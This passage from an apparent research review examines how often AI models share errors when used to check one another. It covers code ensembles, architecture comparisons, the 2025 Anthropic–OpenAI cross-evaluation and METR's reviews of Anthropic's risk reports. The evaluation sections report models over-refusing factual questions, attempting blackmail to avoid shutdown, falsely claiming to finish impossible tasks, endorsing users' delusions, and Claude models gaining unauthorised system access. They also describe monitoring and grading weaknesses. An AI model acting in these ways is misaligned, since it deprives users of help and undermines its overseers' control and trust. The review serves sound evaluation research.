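The average single program had a reliability of 0.88. A vote of three raised this to 0.90, and a vote of five raised it to 0.91. The level of these figures is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's own totals suggest that only about 68% of the remaining programs passed every test. The more useful result is how much of the possible gain voting achieved:

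share of gain = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

| How the group was chosen | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| One language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| One kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

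Voting therefore achieved less than half of the gain that independence would have given, and only about a quarter when one model wrote every version. Using several models mattered more than using several languages, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Each of the 12 models achieved a larger share of the possible gain in groups of three with other models than in groups where it wrote every version.

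The groups from a single model were still more reliable in absolute terms, at 0.94 for five versions compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. Strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they made up more of the single-model groups. Capability again mattered more than difference, as GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best mixed pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five versions, so choosing models carefully can help a developer who doesn't know which one is best.

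As Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts, failures coincided more on difficult inputs. The average z-score for pairs of programs was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Part of this increase is because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and z-scores grow with the number of tests. As correlations, the figures are roughly 0.7 and 0.8.

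Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic mistake of relying on overall properties of a grid, such as its dimensions, instead of examining how its values were arranged. On another problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models avoided it.

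Contest problems have precise specifications and only one correct behaviour, so ambiguity probably caused few of these shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues consider such problems close to a best case for independence. Business software usually has vaguer requirements that change over time, so the models have more chances to make the same wrong guess.

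## Comparing architectures and model families on the same task

The coding experiments in the last section mixed models from many developers, but most developers build transformers. To learn what a network's design contributes, researchers train two designs on the same data and give them the same tests. They usually do this to choose a design for a future model, not to find a good checker. Using the same data makes the comparison fair, but it also removes a difference that might have led the networks to make different mistakes.

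### Matching two designs

In a controlled comparison, both networks train on the same text, split into the same tokens, with about the same amount of computation and number of parameters (the values a network learns). *Mamba-3* (2026), for example, trained every design at four sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, using the same training procedure, and then evaluated them all on the same tests.

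Models with different architectures can't match exactly in both size and computation. A transformer's attention layers compare each token with the ones before it, so its computation grows faster with the length of the text than a state-space model's does. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) estimates that on texts of 8,000 tokens, a transformer with one billion parameters uses about 18% more computation than the state-space model Mamba. *DiffuMamba* (2025) replaced attention layers with Mamba layers and shrank another part of the network to compensate. The Mamba version still had 30% more parameters but needed 18% less computation per token. A small difference in scores may come from such a mismatch.

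### Transformers and state-space models in 2024

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large comparisons. At NVIDIA, the researchers trained a transformer, two versions of Mamba and a hybrid, each with a little over eight billion parameters, using the same data and settings.

After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 46.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the newer Mamba-2 scored 29.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers left out the list of options and measured the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer, the transformer scored 39.2% and Mamba-2 38.2%. Mamba-2 had apparently stored about as much knowledge but had not learned to connect an answer with its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it was only 1.4 points behind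 on the usual version of the test.

The Mamba models had another weakness, recalling details from long text, which more training did not fix. The researchers showed each model a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. The transformer was almost always right with lists of up to about 4,000 tokens, the longest text it had trained on. The Mamba models began to fail at about 500 tokens, often giving a wrong number with several correct digits. Their running summary has a fixed size, so it loses detail as the text gets longer.

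Adding a few attention layers helped. Only four of the hybrid's 56 layers used attention, but after training on 3.5 trillion tokens it beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, averaging 55.8% to the transformer's 53.2%.

### Two recent comparisons

Hybrids have since become common, and recent models from Alibaba, Moonshot and NVIDIA use the design. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, tested it against Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. They replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which also carry forward a memory of fixed size. At each token t, the layer updates its memory S as follows:

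Sₜ = αₜ·Sₜ₋₁·(I − 2βₜ·kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The layer computes a key k and a value v from the current token. The factor α makes old contents fade, the part in brackets weakens or reverses what the memory holds under k, and the last term stores v under k.

The ability to reverse an entry lets the layer follow a series of swaps, such as tracking a ball hidden under one of several shuffled cups. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for arbitrarily many swaps. A network made only of recurrent layers can't hold an arbitrarily long list, because its memory is fixed in size. In small tests, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, and the recurrent network's fell as the list got longer. A hybrid did well at both tasks. On tasks like these, two designs should fail on different items even if they learned from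 the same data.

Merrill and colleagues then trained the full hybrid on up to six trillion tokens. It reached the same MMLU score as Olmo 3 with 49% fewer tokens. The table shows average scores (in %) after the main training run and after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data.

| Kind of test | Olmo 3, main training | Hybrid, main training | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
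| Maths | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The match was closest in the main training run, where the hybrid had 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 had 6.8 billion. In mid-training, the hybrid used a slightly different selection of data and batches twice as large, so its design may not explain its lead in all five rows. The same problem affects a headline result about long documents. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0% and Olmo 3 scored 70.9%, but the two models had been adapted to long texts by different methods. When both used Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9%, which cuts its lead from 14 points to six.

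Most language models write one token at a time from left to right, while a diffusion model fills in many positions over several passes. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) compared Google's DiffusionGemma with a matched left-to-right model, Gemma 4 26B, on three kinds of prompt with checkable answers. Gemma 4 26B scored 70%, 96.7% and 100%, while DiffusionGemma scored 66% to 73%, 93% to 96%, and 100%. The paper doesn't claim that the two are equally accurate, because it used only about 30 prompts of each kind. With so few prompts, chance alone could easily produce a ten-point difference at 70% accuracy.

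On the hardest prompts, each model failed about nine times out of 30. Their scores would be the same whether they failed on the same prompts or different ones.

### What an average score hides

Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, so each makes 200 errors. They may share anywhere from none to all 200 of those errors. If their errors are independent, they share about 40. With an error correlation of ρ, the formula for false agreement gives 40 + 160ρ shared errors.

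| Error correlation | Questions both models miss | First model's errors that the second gets right | Score if someone always picked the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 200 | 100% |
| 0 | 40 | 160 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 88 | 112 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 80% |

Either model would score 80% by itself, so a developer can ignore these differences when choosing a design but needs to know which row applies when using one model to check the other.

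The published scores in the three comparisons above don't show how often the models missed the same questions. After mid-training, Olmo 3 missed 32.7% of the science and technology questions and the hybrid missed 29.1%. If every question counts equally, the share that both models missed could be anywhere from 0% to 29.1%, and it would be about 9.5% if their errors were independent. Both Olmo models are public, so anyone could run them on the same questions and count the shared errors.

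Average scores do show how much two models' errors overlap when one model makes almost no errors. In the phone book test, the transformer was nearly always right, so it and Mamba can't have failed on more than a few of the same items. But most benchmarks aren't built to expose a known weakness of one design.

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) measured how much probability the same two Olmo models gave to the actual next token in books, news, code and web pages. The hybrid gave about 3.9% more probability than the transformer to content words such as nouns and verbs, but only about 2.4% more to function words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage almost vanished where the text repeated a long phrase. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing brackets.

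These results show where the designs differ, which helps identify tasks on which one might catch the other's mistakes. They don't measure overlap, meaning how often both models gave the same token a low probability. Li and Merrill compared the models on each token, but then averaged the differences within each category, which gives only the difference between the two models' averages.

### Counting shared errors between two designs

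*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) did publish the overlap. The study used five pairs of small models, each with a Pythia transformer and a Mamba model of about the same size. All were trained on the same collection of text with the same tokens.

The questions in their first test were too hard to show whether the two designs tend to fail together. On 200 obscure factual questions, the largest Pythia and Mamba models each gave only three right answers. Pythia made factual errors on 187 questions and Mamba on 195, and both made errors on 182. Two models with that many errors on 200 questions must share at least 182, and we would expect about the same number if their errors were independent.

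In a second, more informative test, the researchers took 111 simple facts, such as the capital of Australia, and placed a false version of each among unrelated true statements. They varied the length of the text and the position of the falsehood, which gave 666 items, and asked each model for the fact. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood on 650 items and the largest Mamba model on 566. Both repeated it on 560 items, Pythia alone on 90, and Mamba alone on 6.

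The difference was greater between the two models with 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia repeated 648 falsehoods and Mamba only 186, all of which Pythia also repeated. Their disagreements would have exposed 462 of Pythia's errors and none of Mamba's. If the two models' errors had been independent, comparison with Mamba would have exposed almost the same number of Pythia's errors, about 467. Mamba's advantage came from repeating fewer falsehoods, and there is no sign that it erred on unusually different items.

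For this kind of error, architecture mattered more than the developer or model family. Three Qwen models and a SmolLM model, all with attention layers but with different training data, repeated the falsehood on at least 98.8% of the items with longer texts. The Mamba models with at least 370 million parameters did so on 29% to 76%.

Repeating the falsehood may not have been a mistake, though. The prompts began with worked examples instructing the models to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the false statement was following instructions. State-space models are also known to be worse at retrieving details from what they have read, which may explain some of Mamba's apparent resistance. Sadi and colleagues showed that most of the Mamba models could find a planted fact when they didn't already know the answer, but the check on the largest one used only eight facts. Resisting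 false statements could still be useful in a checker, but nobody has shown that these small, untuned models would make good reviewers.

### Which differences separate errors

Research on image classifiers suggests that training data may separate errors more than architecture does. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 classifiers that sort photographs into categories. They compared a standard network, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it in increasingly basic ways, and counted the images that exactly one model of each pair got right. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and d is the share of images that only one model gets right, then

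share of images that both get wrong = (e₁ + e₂ − d) / 2

Most of the study used only models with an accuracy of 74% to 78%, so a higher d meant fewer shared errors rather than just a weaker model. The number of images that only one model got right was lowest when the second model was the same network retrained from a different random start. It rose with different training settings, then with a different architecture, then with a different training objective, and was highest with a different dataset.

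ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of the images, and ALIGN, which was trained with a different objective and on different data, was right on 75.5%. When the researchers combined the two models' predictions, using a method that favours the more confident model, accuracy rose to 83.4%. Neither model was much better than the other, so the gain must have come from their differences. This is cleaner evidence for the value of combining different models than most studies of language models provide.

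Adding even a much weaker model could improve accuracy. A ResNet-50 went from 76.2% to 77.7% when combined with a version of CLIP that scored only 63.3%. CLIP did better on images of human-made things, and ResNet-50 did better on images of nature. Models with different architectures trained on the same data also had different strengths, but these didn't divide by subject.

The order of the five differences doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the models whose errors differed most from ResNet-50's usually had both a new dataset and a new objective. Language models may also have less to gain, because their developers all draw heavily on the public web and first train their models to predict the next token.

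### Shared wrong answers among 350 language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes in over 350 language models. They used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, with 349 models, and one called Helm, with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

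When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which lowers chance agreement to 12.7%, but the pairs agreed 42.3% of the time on average.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how agreement varies with the characteristics of the two models. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

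| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, two very accurate models from different companies would be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, a shared developer and architecture together mattered more than accuracy. The effect of architecture is hard to interpret because many models on that leaderboard are modified versions of others, so two models with the same architecture may also have started from the same trained network.

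The link with accuracy supports Goel and colleagues' finding, made with a different measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But part of the link may come from the questions. If an answer key is wrong, two good models will both choose the right answer, and the study will count this as a shared error. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may choose those more often.

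Models from different companies can make nearly the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so a developer could have paired them for diversity and gained almost nothing.

These agreement rates don't show how often both models are wrong. In the example of two models with 80% accuracy and independent failures, if they agreed on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, they would give the same wrong answer to 24 of the 1,000 questions. If their failures had a correlation of 0.3, the number would be about 53. Gorbett and colleagues report that in Kim and colleagues' data, the average pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2% of the questions on Helm and 17.7% on Hugging Face.

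Choosing more accurate models can still work better than choosing models whose errors differ. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used models to rank applicants, and judged the results against their own ratings. Firms were most likely to hire the best applicants when they used the latest models from five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but the models were also more accurate.

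Models that learned a task in different ways may make less similar errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared several chat-style models with RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, at sorting political texts into categories. For each pair of models, it measured the overlap in errors by dividing the number of documents both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The chat-style models tended to err on the same documents, while RoBERTa's errors overlapped less with theirs. RoBERTa had learned the categories mainly from labelled examples of the task, whereas the other models relied more on what they already associated with the category names. RoBERTa also has a different architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

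### Why changing the model family helped so little

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether lower error correlation reduces false agreement. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the claims covered subjects such as which country a city is in and whether a film review is positive.

They measured each model's verdict in three ways. The first was the probability the model gave to "Yes" in its text output. The other two were probes, small classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from the numbers the model computes internally as it reads the claim. A mass-mean probe compares those numbers with their averages for true and false claims, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression to separate the two groups.

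With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of the false claims. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The two terms of the formula for false agreement show how this can happen. Suppose two models from the same family each accept 20% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.36. The first term, for independent errors, is 4%, and the second, for correlation, is about 5.8%, so the chance that both models accept the same false claim is about 9.8%. If a pair from different families has the same error rates but a correlation of 0.26, false agreement falls to about 8.2%. But if each model in that pair accepts 23% of false claims, false agreement is about 9.9%, slightly higher than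 for the same-family pair.

Something like this affected the measured averages. Two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than the rest and could appear only in pairs from different families, so Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison without them.

| Probe | Pairs | Overlap expected from independent errors | Extra overlap from correlation | False agreement |
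|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Without the two weaker models, pairing models from different families reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with one kind of probe and not at all with the other. That reduction was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size. The choice of pair mattered far more, since false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets.

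Reading a model's internal state with probes helped more than reading its text, mainly because the probes were more accurate. Models tend to say "Yes" too readily, so the researchers first adjusted the text verdicts to accept the same share of claims as the probes. False agreement was then 13.3% for text and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. Nearly all of the improvement was in the false agreement expected if errors were independent, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The extra overlap from correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes had the advantage of learning from labelled claims, which the text verdicts did not.

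Choosing the pair of models with the least correlated errors could backfire. On a dataset of simple factual statements, that pair jointly accepted 4.9% of the false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. In both cases, the least correlated models were also weaker.

The models judged the claims without reasoning first, so the correlations may differ when a strong model reviews a long piece of work. But a developer can use the same method on real tasks by collecting cases with known answers, running each candidate checker on them, and counting how many of the author model's errors it misses. Kim and colleagues recommend that leaderboards routinely track these overlaps, since they already have every model's answers to the same questions.

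## Laboratories testing each other's models

A developer that measures how often two models fail together still chooses the test questions, and won't test for a weakness it hasn't thought of. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results that August. The exchange changed the people, tests and graders, not just the model doing the review.

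### The 2025 exercise

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Each laboratory compared the results with those of its own models. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out another OpenAI model, o3-pro, because Anthropic's testing tools did not support it well.

According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interrupted the tests. They wanted to find out what the models would try to do in difficult situations, rather than how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use.

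OpenAI tested whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user pushes against them, resists attempts to extract forbidden content, invents facts, or schemes. Anthropic's tests, summarised in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, covered cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and sabotage. Claude-based agents held thousands of long simulated conversations with the models. An investigator agent also carried out 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Claude models did much of the summarising and scoring.

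Anthropic found no model egregiously misaligned. It judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users do harm. On OpenAI's tests, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly at keeping a password secret, and the two Claude models were slightly better than o3 at putting the developer's instructions before the user's.

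OpenAI had built its scheming tests with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Each model attempted 13 simulated tasks, 100 times each. In one, researchers gave the agent an impossible programming job and checked whether it would falsely claim to have finished. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 schemed least, while Anthropic's Opus 4 (with reasoning switched on) and OpenAI's o4-mini ranked near the bottom. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies overall.

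### Refusing and guessing

Each laboratory found that a model from the other company refused too much. In OpenAI's tests of factual knowledge, which did not allow web searches, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. In Anthropic's tests, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% in extreme scenarios, while Sonnet 4's was below 1%. These results are compatible because OpenAI tested whether models would guess at facts, such as a stranger's date of birth, while Anthropic tested whether they would carry out unusual tasks.

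A model's ranking on the factual tests can also depend heavily on the scoring. On questions about real people, the Claude models made very few false statements. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so they differed mainly in how often they answered.

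Suppose two models are each right on half of the questions they answer. Out of 1,000 questions, one that refuses 70% gives 150 right answers and 150 wrong ones, while one that refuses 5% gives 475 of each. The first does better if only errors are counted, and the second if only right answers are. A laboratory that tests only its own models could easily settle on the measure that suits the way it trains them.

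Refusing more often did not make the remaining answers more reliable. On questions about music, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the time and was right on 25% of the questions it did answer, while Opus 4 refused 62% of the time and was right on 50%. Sonnet 4 therefore answered about 5% of all the music questions correctly and about 14% incorrectly. OpenAI says all the models do very well on such questions when they can search the web.

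### New findings and shared weaknesses

Neither company published a list of faults it learned about only through the exchange, so it is hard to say how many there were. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results on misuse and sycophancy largely matched problems it was already working on. It found some of the less conventional tests, such as those on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, useful because they went beyond what it prioritised internally. OpenAI's own tests drew attention to the Claude models' refusals on factual questions, which Anthropic's tests did not cover.

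Both companies' models shared some weaknesses. All of them showed some sycophancy, although Anthropic was less worried about o3. In the worst conversations, a model at first questioned a simulated user's delusions but later endorsed them. This happened most often with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, one model from each company. Every model would attempt blackmail to avoid shutdown if the scenario gave it a strong reason and an obvious opportunity. Every model also sometimes reported its simulated employer for serious crimes.

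Most of the published results are averages, but OpenAI's maths-tutor test gives some indication of how much the models' failures overlapped. The models were instructed to guide a student without revealing the answer, and simulated users tried to persuade them to reveal it. One prompt worked on six of the seven models and settings tested. But o3 and Sonnet 4, which were among the best, tended to fail under different kinds of persuasion, so each could probably have caught some of the other's failures.

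### Whose tests and whose graders

OpenAI had developed many of its tests by looking for prompts that made its own models fail, which gives another company's model an advantage. Suppose two models each fail on a share p = 10% of all possible prompts, with an error correlation of ρ = 0.3. If testers keep only the prompts on which the first model fails, its failure rate on the finished test is 100%. The second model's rate is

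p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 37%

The second model looks much safer, although the two are equally good. The actual bias was smaller, partly because OpenAI had developed most of the scheming tasks against smaller models than o3. OpenAI acknowledges that the Claude models' strong results on conflicting instructions were expected because of this bias. It also makes the near-tie on scheming slightly less favorable to Claude than it looks.

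Most of Anthropic's tests gave OpenAI's models unfamiliar tools in a text format that went against OpenAI's advice for developers. The unfamiliar tools probably put the models at a disadvantage, and the format may have lowered the reasoning models' scores. OpenAI's tests had a similar problem because it tried to treat all the models alike. It left out "developer messages", which can give instructions to its own models but have no equivalent for Claude. With a developer message, GPT‑4.1's score on the tutor test rose above 0.75, and o3's exceeded 0.98.

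OpenAI has since published advice on third-party evaluations. For a controlled comparison, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and using either one shared set of tools or a few standard sets chosen in advance. The 2025 exercise was less tightly controlled, and OpenAI warned at the time against drawing sweeping conclusions from it.

The automatic graders made mistakes too. In one of OpenAI's tests, a landlord asked what to say to keep certain groups of tenants out without breaking the law. Sonnet 4 refused and received credit. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, that apply equally to everyone, and the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models, which often redirected requests that other models would simply refuse. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that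 grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models in that test.

Anthropic relied on Claude as a grader, and model judges may favour their own family. Such a bias could have made o3's lead over Opus 4 look smaller or GPT-4o's results look worse, but it can't explain why o3 led. Both companies published findings unfavourable to their own models, which is some reason to trust the exercise despite its flaws.

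### Tests since 2025

No second exchange seems to have been published. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had come close to arranging another. OpenAI said the same month that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes plans for a joint standards body, without government oversight, that could start by early 2027.

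In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations to look for harmful behaviour by AI agents, using its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The simulations covered far more models than the 2025 exercise, but the testing went in only one direction, and Anthropic alone designed it. Anthropic has also released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Outsiders can use it to run similar tests without an agreement between companies, but everyone who relies on it may miss the same problems.

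Rivals can also stop cooperating. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) notes that Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute over the terms of service, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

### Review by METR

An outside organisation can work with several competitors at once, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

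In October 2026, METR, an outside institution, reviewed a broader document, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. The *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims, among other things, that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. It also includes a review of the argument by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

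In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

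A count of verdicts would record this as agreement, although the reviewers rejected much of the reasoning behind Anthropic's conclusion. The difference matters for later models because a case that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Another model, however capable, could not have learned this from the public report alone. But the review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so METR had little chance of noticing anything that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed.

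On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it would expand METR's access. Six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

METR next drew on extensive private data to examine the risks of using AI to automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

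Readers can't check all of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence. OpenAI could hardly have done this review, because Anthropic was withholding the evidence from companies like it.

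### What a different institution adds

Preparing material for outside reviewers can expose a mistake before they have read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI agent carried out the search and missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR.

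The fourth incident was not in the 141,000 transcripts, so a second model reading the same set would not have found it. METR did not find it either, but its review gave Anthropic a reason to recheck which transcripts it had. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

Institutions also differ in their incentives. A developer benefits from concluding that its own models are safe. A competitor has more reason to look for faults, but if the testing is mutual, it may hold back to avoid harsh scrutiny of its own models. METR has no competing model to sell, but it depends on the developer for access.

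That dependence is one of the objections in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), which argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the science behind their tests.

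People who share friends, ideas and methods may overlook the same risks, much as models trained on similar text do. Nobody has measured how strongly errors correlate between institutions. METR's published criticisms show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, which partly answers the objection. But if METR considers a model unsafe, it can't stop Anthropic from using or releasing it.

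## Checks that do not rely on a model's judgement

METR's reviewers and Anthropic's staff could overlook the same risk, just as two models can accept the same false claim. An outside check, such as running a program, avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on what anyone believes. In the earlier example, two models with the highest possible error correlation both accepted 50 false claims out of 1,000, and a third model with the same misconceptions would accept those 50 too. If each claim were that a piece of code works, and tests exposed 60% of faulty code whether or not it fooled the models, the tests would catch about 30 of the 50.

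### Running code against tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. In the Open Library case, a test could have run a search with all four filter categories and counted how many reached the query. The count would have been one instead of four, even if every model that read the loop had approved the code. OpenAI's code reviewer can run code as well as read it, so it can use this kind of evidence.

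A test exposes a bug only if one of its inputs triggers the bug. The geometry fault in the coding agents' anti-missile programs, for example, affected so few inputs that the faulty versions passed all their random tests. A test also needs a correct expected output. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. The tests can then show whether the code does what the model intended, but not whether the intention was right.

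Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Engineers had screened these problems before the benchmark came out in 2024. In the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for about 82 of these problems (59.4%).

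In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function whose name the problem description never mentioned, so a program that fixed the bug without creating that function failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. If none of the other 362 problems were flawed, 16.4% of the benchmark would be flawed. The audit was also unlikely to reveal tests that accept wrong programs, since a model whose wrong program passes appears to have solved the problem.

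Overly specific tests may favour a model that saw the original fix during training, because it can recall the expected function name. OpenAI gave such exposure as another reason to stop relying on the benchmark. People can at least use a strong model's repeated failures to decide which tests to reread, which is how this audit found its cases.

### Proof checkers

A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Lean is a language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement. A person or a model then writes a proof, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof must not contain gaps, which Lean allows with the keyword "sorry", or new axioms that assume what it should establish.

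A confident explanation has no effect on a proof assistant's kernel. Even if every model judges a false lemma to be true, none can write a proof of it that the kernel accepts, unless the kernel has a bug.

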